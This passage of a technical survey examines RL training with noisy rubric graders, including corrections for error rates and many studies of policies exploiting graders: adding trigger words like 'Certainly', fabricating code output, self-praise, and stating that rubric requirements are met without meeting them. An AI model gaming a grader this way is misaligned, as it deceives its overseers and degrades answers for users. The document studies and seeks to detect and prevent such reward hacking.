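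A rubric grader usually judges each response separately, so its random errors resemble the more harmful patterns. Real errors may be partly shared across responses to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of rule-based answer checkers in which errors on eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, although the prompt's difficulty may account for part of it. Shared errors are also more harmful in practice than in this experiment, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up. A grader that reverses the meaning of one prompt's criterion will probably do so every time, leaving no correct updates to outweigh the wrong ones.

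### Why studies disagree about the final result

The disagreement is partly about when training stops. A policy that learns more slowly will score lower after a fixed number of steps, even if it would eventually reach the same score.

Regularisation can lower that level too. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and grading errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this balance is worse with errors than without, and Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their model. If the starting model gets a prompt right 20% of the time and the penalty is very strong, with a coefficient of 1, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final success rate of 68% for a perfect grader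 and 41% for one with both error rates at 0.25.

The penalty probably doesn't explain the large losses in Gupta and Joshi's own experiments. With their coefficient of 0.01, the formula gives a final success rate of almost 100% even when $J$ is 0.1. They point instead to the fixed number of passes over the data and the lack of clipping, a limit on how far one step can move the policy. In a short test with 50 steps, adding standard clipping raised the accuracy of noisy training by 5.7 to 6.8 points. The test had no run with correct rewards, so it doesn't show how much of this improvement is specific to noise.

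The model's earlier training also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards, with a $J$ of zero, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause. Clipping may have amplified behaviors the Qwen model already had, or its training data may have included the benchmark. Either way, improvement under noisy rewards doesn't prove that the rewards were informative. This is a problem for most of this literature, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

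Most of these experiments use code or mathematics, where a program can determine the true reward. The role of $J$ should carry over to any rubric criterion with random errors, because it follows from the algebra. The sizes of the losses may not carry over, because a rubric gives partial credit, its criteria can have very different error rates, and a language model's errors often depend on how a response is written. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment with rubrics in which negating the criteria cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out caused a gradual decline. They compare negating criteria to a negative $J$ and leaving them out to a smaller positive $J$.

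### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows the error rates, it can correct each reward $\tilde{r}$ before training:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - a}{J}$$

If the grader fails 10% of good responses and passes 10% of bad ones, the corrected reward is 1.125 for a pass and −0.125 for a fail. A good response then earns 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, the same as with a perfect grader.

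Under GRPO, this correction alone changes nothing, because it only shifts and scales all the rewards together. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. They take the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part caused by errors, and use the square root of what remains. In the example with half the responses bad, the variance is 0.391, and errors account for 0.141 of it. That leaves 0.25, so the divisor is 0.5 and the gap returns to 2.0.

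Their GRPO experiments provide only weak evidence that this helps in practice. The full correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one pretrained reward model as the grader, and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. But a version of the correction that should have no effect reached only 72.8% with the first grader, compared with 76.5% without correction. If chance can produce a difference of 3.7 points between equivalent methods, gains of less than 3 points from single runs are inconclusive.

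The largest gains came with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When Llama-3.2-1B trained with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the correction raised its accuracy from 53.0% to 68.5%, higher than the 65.7% it reached with correct rewards. In this variant, the corrected advantages are the uncorrected ones divided by $J$. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels a constant change in the size of the updates, so the correction should act mainly by making the KL penalty relatively weaker. That alone seems unlikely to produce such a large gain. With a pretrained reward model as the grader, the largest gain was 6.7 points.

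The correction could be more useful for a rubric. Dividing each weight by its criterion's $J$ changes the weights of 5 and 3 in the earlier example to 10 and 3.33, which restores their intended ratio in the expected rewards. GRPO doesn't cancel this, because the two weights change by different factors. However, the correction also increases the scatter in the rewards, since errors on the first criterion now move the reward twice as far.

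A team would also need a good estimate of each $J$. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated theirs from 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers, and their formula guarantees an error of at most 0.108 with 95% confidence. That is 18% of $J$ for one of their two mathematics graders and 24% for the other. An ordinary confidence interval would be narrower. But they made the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, and a grader may miss a policy's own mistakes at a different rate. Most rubric criteria belong to a single prompt and will never have hundreds of labelled responses, so a team would have to pool similar criteria and assume they share an error rate.

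Gupta and Joshi describe another correction that needs only the false negative rate, which a small second model estimates by rechecking about 10% of rejected answers. The correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test with artificial errors, but only by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. It failed when the errors came from reference answers that reproduced the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied.

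### What repeated calls can remove

Averaging several calls to the same grader does not require estimating its error rates, but like a majority vote, it cannot remove a misreading that recurs in every call. In the example where half the responses are bad and both error rates are 0.1, errors contribute 0.09 to the reward's variance, and one call gives an advantage gap of 1.6. If all the errors are independent between calls, averaging five calls reduces the 0.09 to 0.018 and raises the gap to 1.90. If half of the 0.09 comes from errors that recur in every call, five calls raise the gap only to 1.73, and no number of calls can raise it above 1.77.

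The improvement may be smaller in practice. When Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority verdict of three runs, $J$ rose by only between 0.024 and 0.05. Shared errors limit the gain from averaging different models. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes. If nine graders in this example overlapped as much, averaging them would raise the gap to about 1.78.

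## What happens when the policy can exploit grading errors

A policy may learn to exploit a misreading that the grader makes in every call. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must be able to produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Suppose a grader passes every response that contains a certain phrase and makes no other errors. If 1% of bad responses contain the phrase, the grader's false positive rate is 1% and its J is 0.99. A second grader, whose only error is to pass 20% of bad responses at random, has a J of 0.8, so it looks much worse. But if a group of 16 responses has three good ones and one bad one with the phrase, the first grader gives those four a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The four each get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the update reinforces the phrase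 as strongly as a good answer.

A random false positive gets the same boost, but most similar responses fail, so bad responses still earn less than good ones on average. The phrase earns the full reward on every prompt, whereas a good answer has to fit its own prompt. If training raises the share of bad responses that contain the phrase to 90%, the exploited grader's false positive rate also rises to 90% and its J falls to 0.10, although the grader hasn't changed, while the random grader's false positive rate stays at 20%.

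The phrase can be rare at the start. If 1% of responses contain it, it appears in about 15% of groups of 16. Once 5% of responses contain it, it appears in 56% of those groups.

### A controlled comparison

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random and systematic grading errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer to each sum, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps and tested them on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo 16.2%.

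| Error added to the checker | Qwen: correct answers | OLMo: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly passes 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly fails 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
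| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives did little harm because the policies learned to avoid the notation that triggered them. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repeated words that misled the language detector.

The systematic false positives did far more damage. With the "Certainly" rule, the policy mostly reasoned correctly and just added the word at the start. Once nearly every response passed, the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and progress stopped. With the "python" rule, the policy wrote Python-like code and then made up the program's output. Training reinforced this habit, which produces wrong answers, and accuracy collapsed.

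Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} \hat{A}^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and $\hat{A}^*_i$ is the advantage response $i$ would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. The researchers trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the main pattern:

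| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

If a phrase that triggers false positives tends to accompany correct answers, it spreads along with them, and accuracy levels off too early. A common trigger phrase that accompanies wrong answers causes a collapse. A rarer one tends to disappear, because training also reinforces correct answers, which seldom contain it. The initial rate of a rare false positive therefore doesn't show whether it will ruin a run or have no effect.

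A lower initial false positive rate can even accompany a worse final policy. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer false positives at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policy trained with it ended up worse. Exploitability also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

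Training went better when the error was less consistent. When the "python" rule worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policies didn't exploit it. With the perfect checker used on every tenth step, runs that had plateaued early were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

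The main results held across three repetitions and with a 32-billion-parameter model. However, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that these errors were injected, whereas real ones come with the checker a team already uses. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which natural errors did less damage. Incomplete tests for Python problems passed some wrong programs and inflated the training reward. But accuracy on other problems didn't fall, and the false positives didn't multiply over 800 steps, so a policy can't necessarily exploit a systematic error.

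### Exploitation of real rubric graders

Deliberately crafted text can make many language-model graders approve worthless responses, but a policy can also find graders' weaknesses by trial and error. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happens with ordinary graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another for each field. They compared the graders' verdicts with those of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on the rewards. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel less often than GPT-OSS-120B did in both fields. In science, it agreed on 75.8% of verdicts, compared with 92.1% for GPT-OSS-120B.

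Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate on 300 test prompts per field:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik} U_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik}}$$

$N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training grader now credits criterion $k$ on prompt $i$ but did not at the previous checkpoint. $U_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject that credit, and $w_{ik}$ is the criterion's weight. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects the credit for criteria with a total weight of 8, the rate is 8/20, or 40%.

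With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When GPT-4o-mini graded larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, in medicine, their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The share of newly gained credits that are false can rise even when the grader makes no more false positives than before. If a policy gains 60 genuine and 40 false credits early in training, then 20 genuine and 40 false credits later, the share rises from 40% to 67% only because real progress has slowed. But the rewards show that false credits did build up. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, while the panel's average score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled.

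The panel also makes mistakes. Measured against about 3,200 expert verdicts per field, its members had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but GPT-OSS-120B did as well as the panel's members, at 80.2 and 80.1. The contrast between the two training graders is therefore credible, but some of the 15% to 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's credits that the panel rejected may be panel errors or cases where careful graders would disagree.

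Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, graded by GPT-4.1. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They describe this as losing a quarter of the gain, but by their scores the loss is about a fifth. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. Each setting had only one run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

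The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types:

| Type of failure | Share of wrong credits | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | Passes a criterion with several requirements when the response meets only some |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | Credits a claim or reason that the response never states |
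| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepts a related concept, or anything on the same topic |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. That mix barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have produced more of the same errors rather than new kinds. The grading prompt included an instruction to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it, but missing parts were still the largest single cause of wrong credits, at 32.9%. Splitting compound criteria in the rubric, as a codebook writer would, may therefore help more than adding another instruction.

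### When the grader is right but the rubric is incomplete

A better grader doesn't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and compared its responses to 500 prompts with those of the original model. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the responses got worse:

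| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics encouraged the policy to write more. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims, although meeting more of the rubric was not associated with a higher share of false claims.

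However, the prompt for the evaluation without a rubric listed conciseness as a quality to rate and told the graders to score a long response with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The evaluation therefore emphasised much of what the training rubrics neglected. Nobody asked patients or physicians which responses they preferred. The drop in factual correctness is a serious fault by almost any standard, but how much the extra length matters depends on the reader.

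A better grader reduced the harm but did not remove the conflict between the rubric and overall quality. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader lowered the overall medical rating by 2.26 points, while training with GPT-OSS-120B, the better grader, lowered it by 0.95. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three large models on every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. They show the current policy the rubric and have it write ten responses per prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view:

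$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $o$ is a response written by the policy when given rubric $C$, $x$ is the prompt, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy without the rubric behaves more like the policy with it.

This works as a target because the policy does much better when it can read the criteria. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored responses written with the criteria visible between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary responses never exceeded 0.38. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until about the end, so they gave no indication of when to stop training.

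Two smooth curves are more likely to correlate highly when both rise for much of a run, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The practical gain was also small. In the tests with three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak gave panel scores at most 0.13% below the best, while relying on the training grader gave scores 0.45% to 1.81% below it.

The gap has a more basic limit because it tracks how well a policy follows the rubric. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. The gap can therefore indicate that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that following the rubric is making the policy worse.

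### How long it takes a policy to find a bias

Nobody knows in advance which weaknesses a policy will exploit in an ordinary grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL in which the grading bias is known. One grader scores each response against the rubric, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects a chosen feature. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers could see when the policy began to earn the bonus while doing worse on the task.

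The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, one for each combination of two datasets and four rewarded features. The datasets were VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which supplied medical conversations. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where the gap between the two rewards and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

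| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | Not reported | Not exploited |
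| HealthBench | Output format | Not reported | Not exploited |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful responses. If 10% of successful responses and 18% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the ratio is about 0.5. Features with low ratios took longer to spread, probably because improving at the task also made them less common. This pattern fits the results on conditional advantage, but it is based on only six runs. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy didn't exploit the other two features because it rarely produced them.

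A short run without exploitation is weak evidence that a bias is harmless. In their arithmetic runs, Egashira and colleagues found that rare triggers associated with wrong answers tended to disappear, but they limited those runs to 300 steps. In CHERRL, the policy began exploiting self-praise after step 450. The tasks and rewards differ, so exploitation wouldn't necessarily have appeared in longer arithmetic runs.

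After onset, features spread faster when the policy could produce them more easily. Most features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The exception was the output format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made the policy find biases sooner but hardly changed how fast the format spread afterwards.

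Exploitation also affected scores on separate tests. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Some policies that exploited grading errors did as well as the others on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, possibly because its grader has some of the same preferences.

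Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs without access to the separate rewards. It compares early and late responses, hypothesizes what the shortcut is and narrows down when the exploitation began. Its best version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors missed the exploitation in three runs. The comparison covers only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

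Injecting a bias can show how a known shortcut spreads and whether a detector finds it, but not which biases a natural grader has or how strong they are. The researchers chose features that a grader can recognise and gave them the same bonus on every prompt. A natural bias may affect only certain criteria, or appear only in combination with others. The supposedly clean score also came from a language model with its own undetected biases. Step 68 or 478 is therefore weak evidence of when exploitation would begin in an ordinary run.

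### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy is to ignore a random share of the rubric at each training step, which makes each criterion a less dependable source of reward (*Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable under GRPO. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

GPT-4o-mini graded the policies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them more strictly on other medical and science prompts. When the 8-billion-parameter medical policy was trained without dropout, its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

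| Policy size | Medicine: no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results for the largest policy are the most convincing, because both dropout rates produced a gain of 6 to 7 points. The medical gains are less certain. When Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, the policy scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than without dropout. Nearly all the other settings were run only once.

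Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. The best scores during training were similar with and without it, so a team that can run a stricter grader at regular checkpoints might gain as much by stopping early. The grading errors also remained. For the largest medical policy, GPT-4o-mini passed but Claude rejected 37.2% of all criteria with 50% dropout, compared with 40.4% without it.

Dropping more of the rubric didn't always help. With 60% dropped, the medical score was 0.5 points lower than with no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered that score by 1.2 points, possibly because this concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

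Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same behaviour and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together is meant to fix this, and it raised scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points compared with dropping them separately. The 2.8-point gain was relative to the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter runs. In the earlier pair of runs, dropping similar criteria together scored 1.1 points lower.

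### Asking the grader for evidence

A grader can also require proof that a response contains what it claims to. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that one of their science policies had learned to state that it met the requirements instead of meeting them. The policy had first learned to imitate answers that a stronger model wrote while seeing the rubric, and then trained with Qwen3-32B as the grader. A search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses.

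The researchers had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged responses with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged responses lost an average of about 0.57 each. Before training with the same grader, another policy had learned from the stronger model's word-by-word probabilities on the policy's own responses. Only 1.7% of its responses were flagged, and regrading lowered its average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. A policy's earlier training can therefore greatly affect how easily it exploits the same grader.

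For the final comparison of training methods, Wang, Shi and colleagues graded more strictly, requiring GPT-4o-mini to quote the passage that met each content criterion. They then checked that the quotations appeared in the responses. They don't report scores for the same responses with and without this requirement, so we can't tell how much it affected the scores.

Neither procedure supplied rewards during training, so the large drop after regrading shows that a better instruction can expose this kind of exploitation, but not that it would prevent it. A policy trained with that instruction might learn to write passages that merely look like evidence. A quotation requirement should help most when a grader would otherwise credit something the response never states, but it can't establish that the quoted statement is true or matters to the person asking.

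### Stronger graders and graders that reason

The results with GPT-OSS-120B suggest that a stronger grader reduces exploitation. A team can also retrain its grader on errors that a policy has already found. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, this retraining cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. Newly discovered triggers still fooled the retrained graders 8.75% to 31% of the time.

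Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether graders that reason before they decide are harder to exploit (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference grader and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings from 0 to 9. Some of these models gave a rating immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. After this training, the two kinds agreed with the reference grader almost equally well on a fixed test.

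When policies were trained with graders that didn't reason, the training reward kept rising while the reference grader's scores eventually fell. Giving these graders a rubric written by the reference grader didn't solve the problem. When the graders reasoned, the reference scores became very high. The reference grader rated a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader far above one trained with a 14-billion-parameter grader that didn't reason.

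However, the policies trained with reasoning graders had earned those scores by exploiting the reference grader too. They had learned a fixed pattern of response that the reference grader rated highly even though it didn't carry out the request, and even though the grader's instructions included a rule against responses written to inflate scores. The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades Arena-Hard. Gupta and Joshi report a win rate of 89.6% in creative writing against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy was a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model than either grader.

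These graders gave overall ratings, so graders that give separate verdicts on specific criteria might be harder to fool in this way. But rising scores from both the training grader and any reference panel don't prove that a policy has improved, because it may instead have found a weakness they share. Liu, Yu and colleagues could tell which had happened only by reading the responses.

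## Which grader properties lead to a better policy

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of responses predicts only roughly how good a policy it will train. In one study from the survey by Gupta and Joshi, training with graders that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The survey reports no results for graders between these values, so it doesn't show how accurate a grader must be for training to help.

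A grader with 81% accuracy and equal false positive and false negative rates would have a Youden index of 0.62. Random errors at that rate should slow learning without reversing it. The harm may have come from errors that the policies learned to exploit. Alternatively, the accuracy may be inflated because most of the test cases had the same correct verdict.

Other comparisons also favour stronger graders. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiments by Plesner and colleagues, training reached a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested policies on 200 held-out problems. With two weaker graders, a policy's accuracy fell from about 33% to 9% and 2% by step 150. With the strongest grader, accuracy stayed flat, with no detectable gain. Graders' pass rates on the held-out answers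 rose nonetheless, in one case from 57% to 91%.

The policies in that study did solve more of their training problems, mainly because their randomly sampled answers moved closer to the answer that was already most likely. With one of the graders, accuracy on sampled answers to the held-out problems rose by 13 and 23 percentage points for two policies, while the accuracy of their most likely answers changed by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, within the margin of error.

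Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B on medical and science prompts, with either Qwen2.5-3B or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. They evaluated each policy on two tests in its field. The policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.1 to 3.4 points higher in 15 of 16 comparisons across two verdict formats. However, GPT-OSS-120B graded the tests, and it may share some preferences with GPT-OSS-20B.

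A much more accurate grader can improve the policy only slightly. xVerify, a model trained to check answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward added only 0.8 points. Math-Verify's errors may have done little harm because the policy learned to write answers in notation that Math-Verify accepts.

In another study from the survey, a grader that worked through a checklist trained better policies than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. RewardBench doesn't directly test how well a grader ranks one policy's responses to the same prompt, or how easily a policy can exploit the grader's errors.

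### Ratings and yes-or-no verdicts

Zhang, Li and colleagues also compared verdict formats using the same grader. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. Ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B but only three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. A larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, did better with ratings on three of four tests.

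Ratings were not consistently more accurate than true-or-false verdicts. With GPT-OSS-20B, they were less accurate in all four settings, even though they usually trained the better policy. But the two accuracy figures aren't fully comparable. The researchers checked true-or-false verdicts against the majority verdict of three stronger models, but checked ratings against those models' average rating and counted a rating one point off as 90% right.

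Ties are a plausible explanation. In the earlier example with 15 tied pairs out of 28, six of the eight responses have a reward of 0.8 and get the same advantage, +0.47, so the update treats them as equally good. If ratings spread the six evenly from 0.70 to 0.90, no pair is tied and their advantages range from +0.09 to +0.83, so the update reinforces the highest-rated of them most. In the experiments, ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. The finer differences help only if they reflect quality, which may be why ratings helped less with the weaker grader.

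### Explanations and batching

Zhang, Li and colleagues found that giving the verdict before the explanation usually worked better than the more common reverse order. It gave the best or joint-best policy in all eight comparisons with the other formats when Qwen2.5-3B was the grader, and in four of eight when GPT-OSS-20B was. They suggest that a weak grader's faulty explanation can lead it to a wrong verdict.

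If that were the main reason, leaving out the explanation should help too. But with Qwen2.5-3B, giving only the verdict beat explaining first in just four of eight comparisons. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence the verdict. Any advantage of explaining afterwards over not explaining at all must come from the wording of the prompt or chance.

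Tie rates alone also can't explain which policies scored higher in these experiments. With Qwen2.5-3B, putting the verdict before the explanation increased the share of tied pairs in all four settings, yet the policies scored higher on every test than those trained with explanations first. When GPT-OSS-20B graded Qwen3-1.7B's medical responses without explanations, 69.4% of pairs were tied and 38.8% of groups provided no learning signal. With explanations first, 34.8% of pairs were tied and 6.2% of groups provided no signal. The policies still scored almost the same on HealthBench, at 0.262 and 0.261. The figures for ties cover only the first 80 steps of one run per setting.

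Judging all the criteria in one call saves money but tends to make the grader worse. It lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and trained the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric. For Qwen3-1.7B in science, the share of groups without a learning signal rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the score on held-out prompts from the training source fell from 0.516 to 0.494. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B policy, single-call and per-criterion grading won two tests each, so a team with a capable grader may reasonably accept the loss to avoid seven or eight calls per response.

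### Five graders with the same rubrics

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different graders, using the rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. Each grader gave one overall rating per response. The table shows the trained policies' HealthBench scores. GPT-4o-mini graded both the main test and the short one. GLM-5.3-Flash, from another developer, regraded the main test.

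| Training grader | Main test, 8,192-token limit | Main test, regraded | Short test, 1,024-token limit | Responses at the short limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | Not reported | 0.266 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.310 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | Not reported | 0.208 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 0.317 | 76.4% |
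| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 0.296 | 42.9% |

On the main test, the policy trained with the best grader scored 4.3 points higher than the one trained with the worst, a gap slightly larger than the 3.9 points that training with the worst grader added to the untrained policy's score. The reported intervals, about one point either way, account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. On GPQA-Diamond, averages over five runs per grader ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

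GPT-4o-mini's first place is surprising, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies exploited its errors. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which explains part of its lead. When GLM-5.3-Flash graded the test instead, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini fell more than two points behind the one trained with DeepSeek. The runs may also have ended before exploitation did much damage. They lasted only 100 steps, whereas the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini kept improving on HealthBench until step 200.

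GPT-4o, a more expensive model from the same developer, did not produce a better policy as a grader. The policy trained with it scored 0.335, or 0.285 after regrading, and grading cost $18.42 per run.

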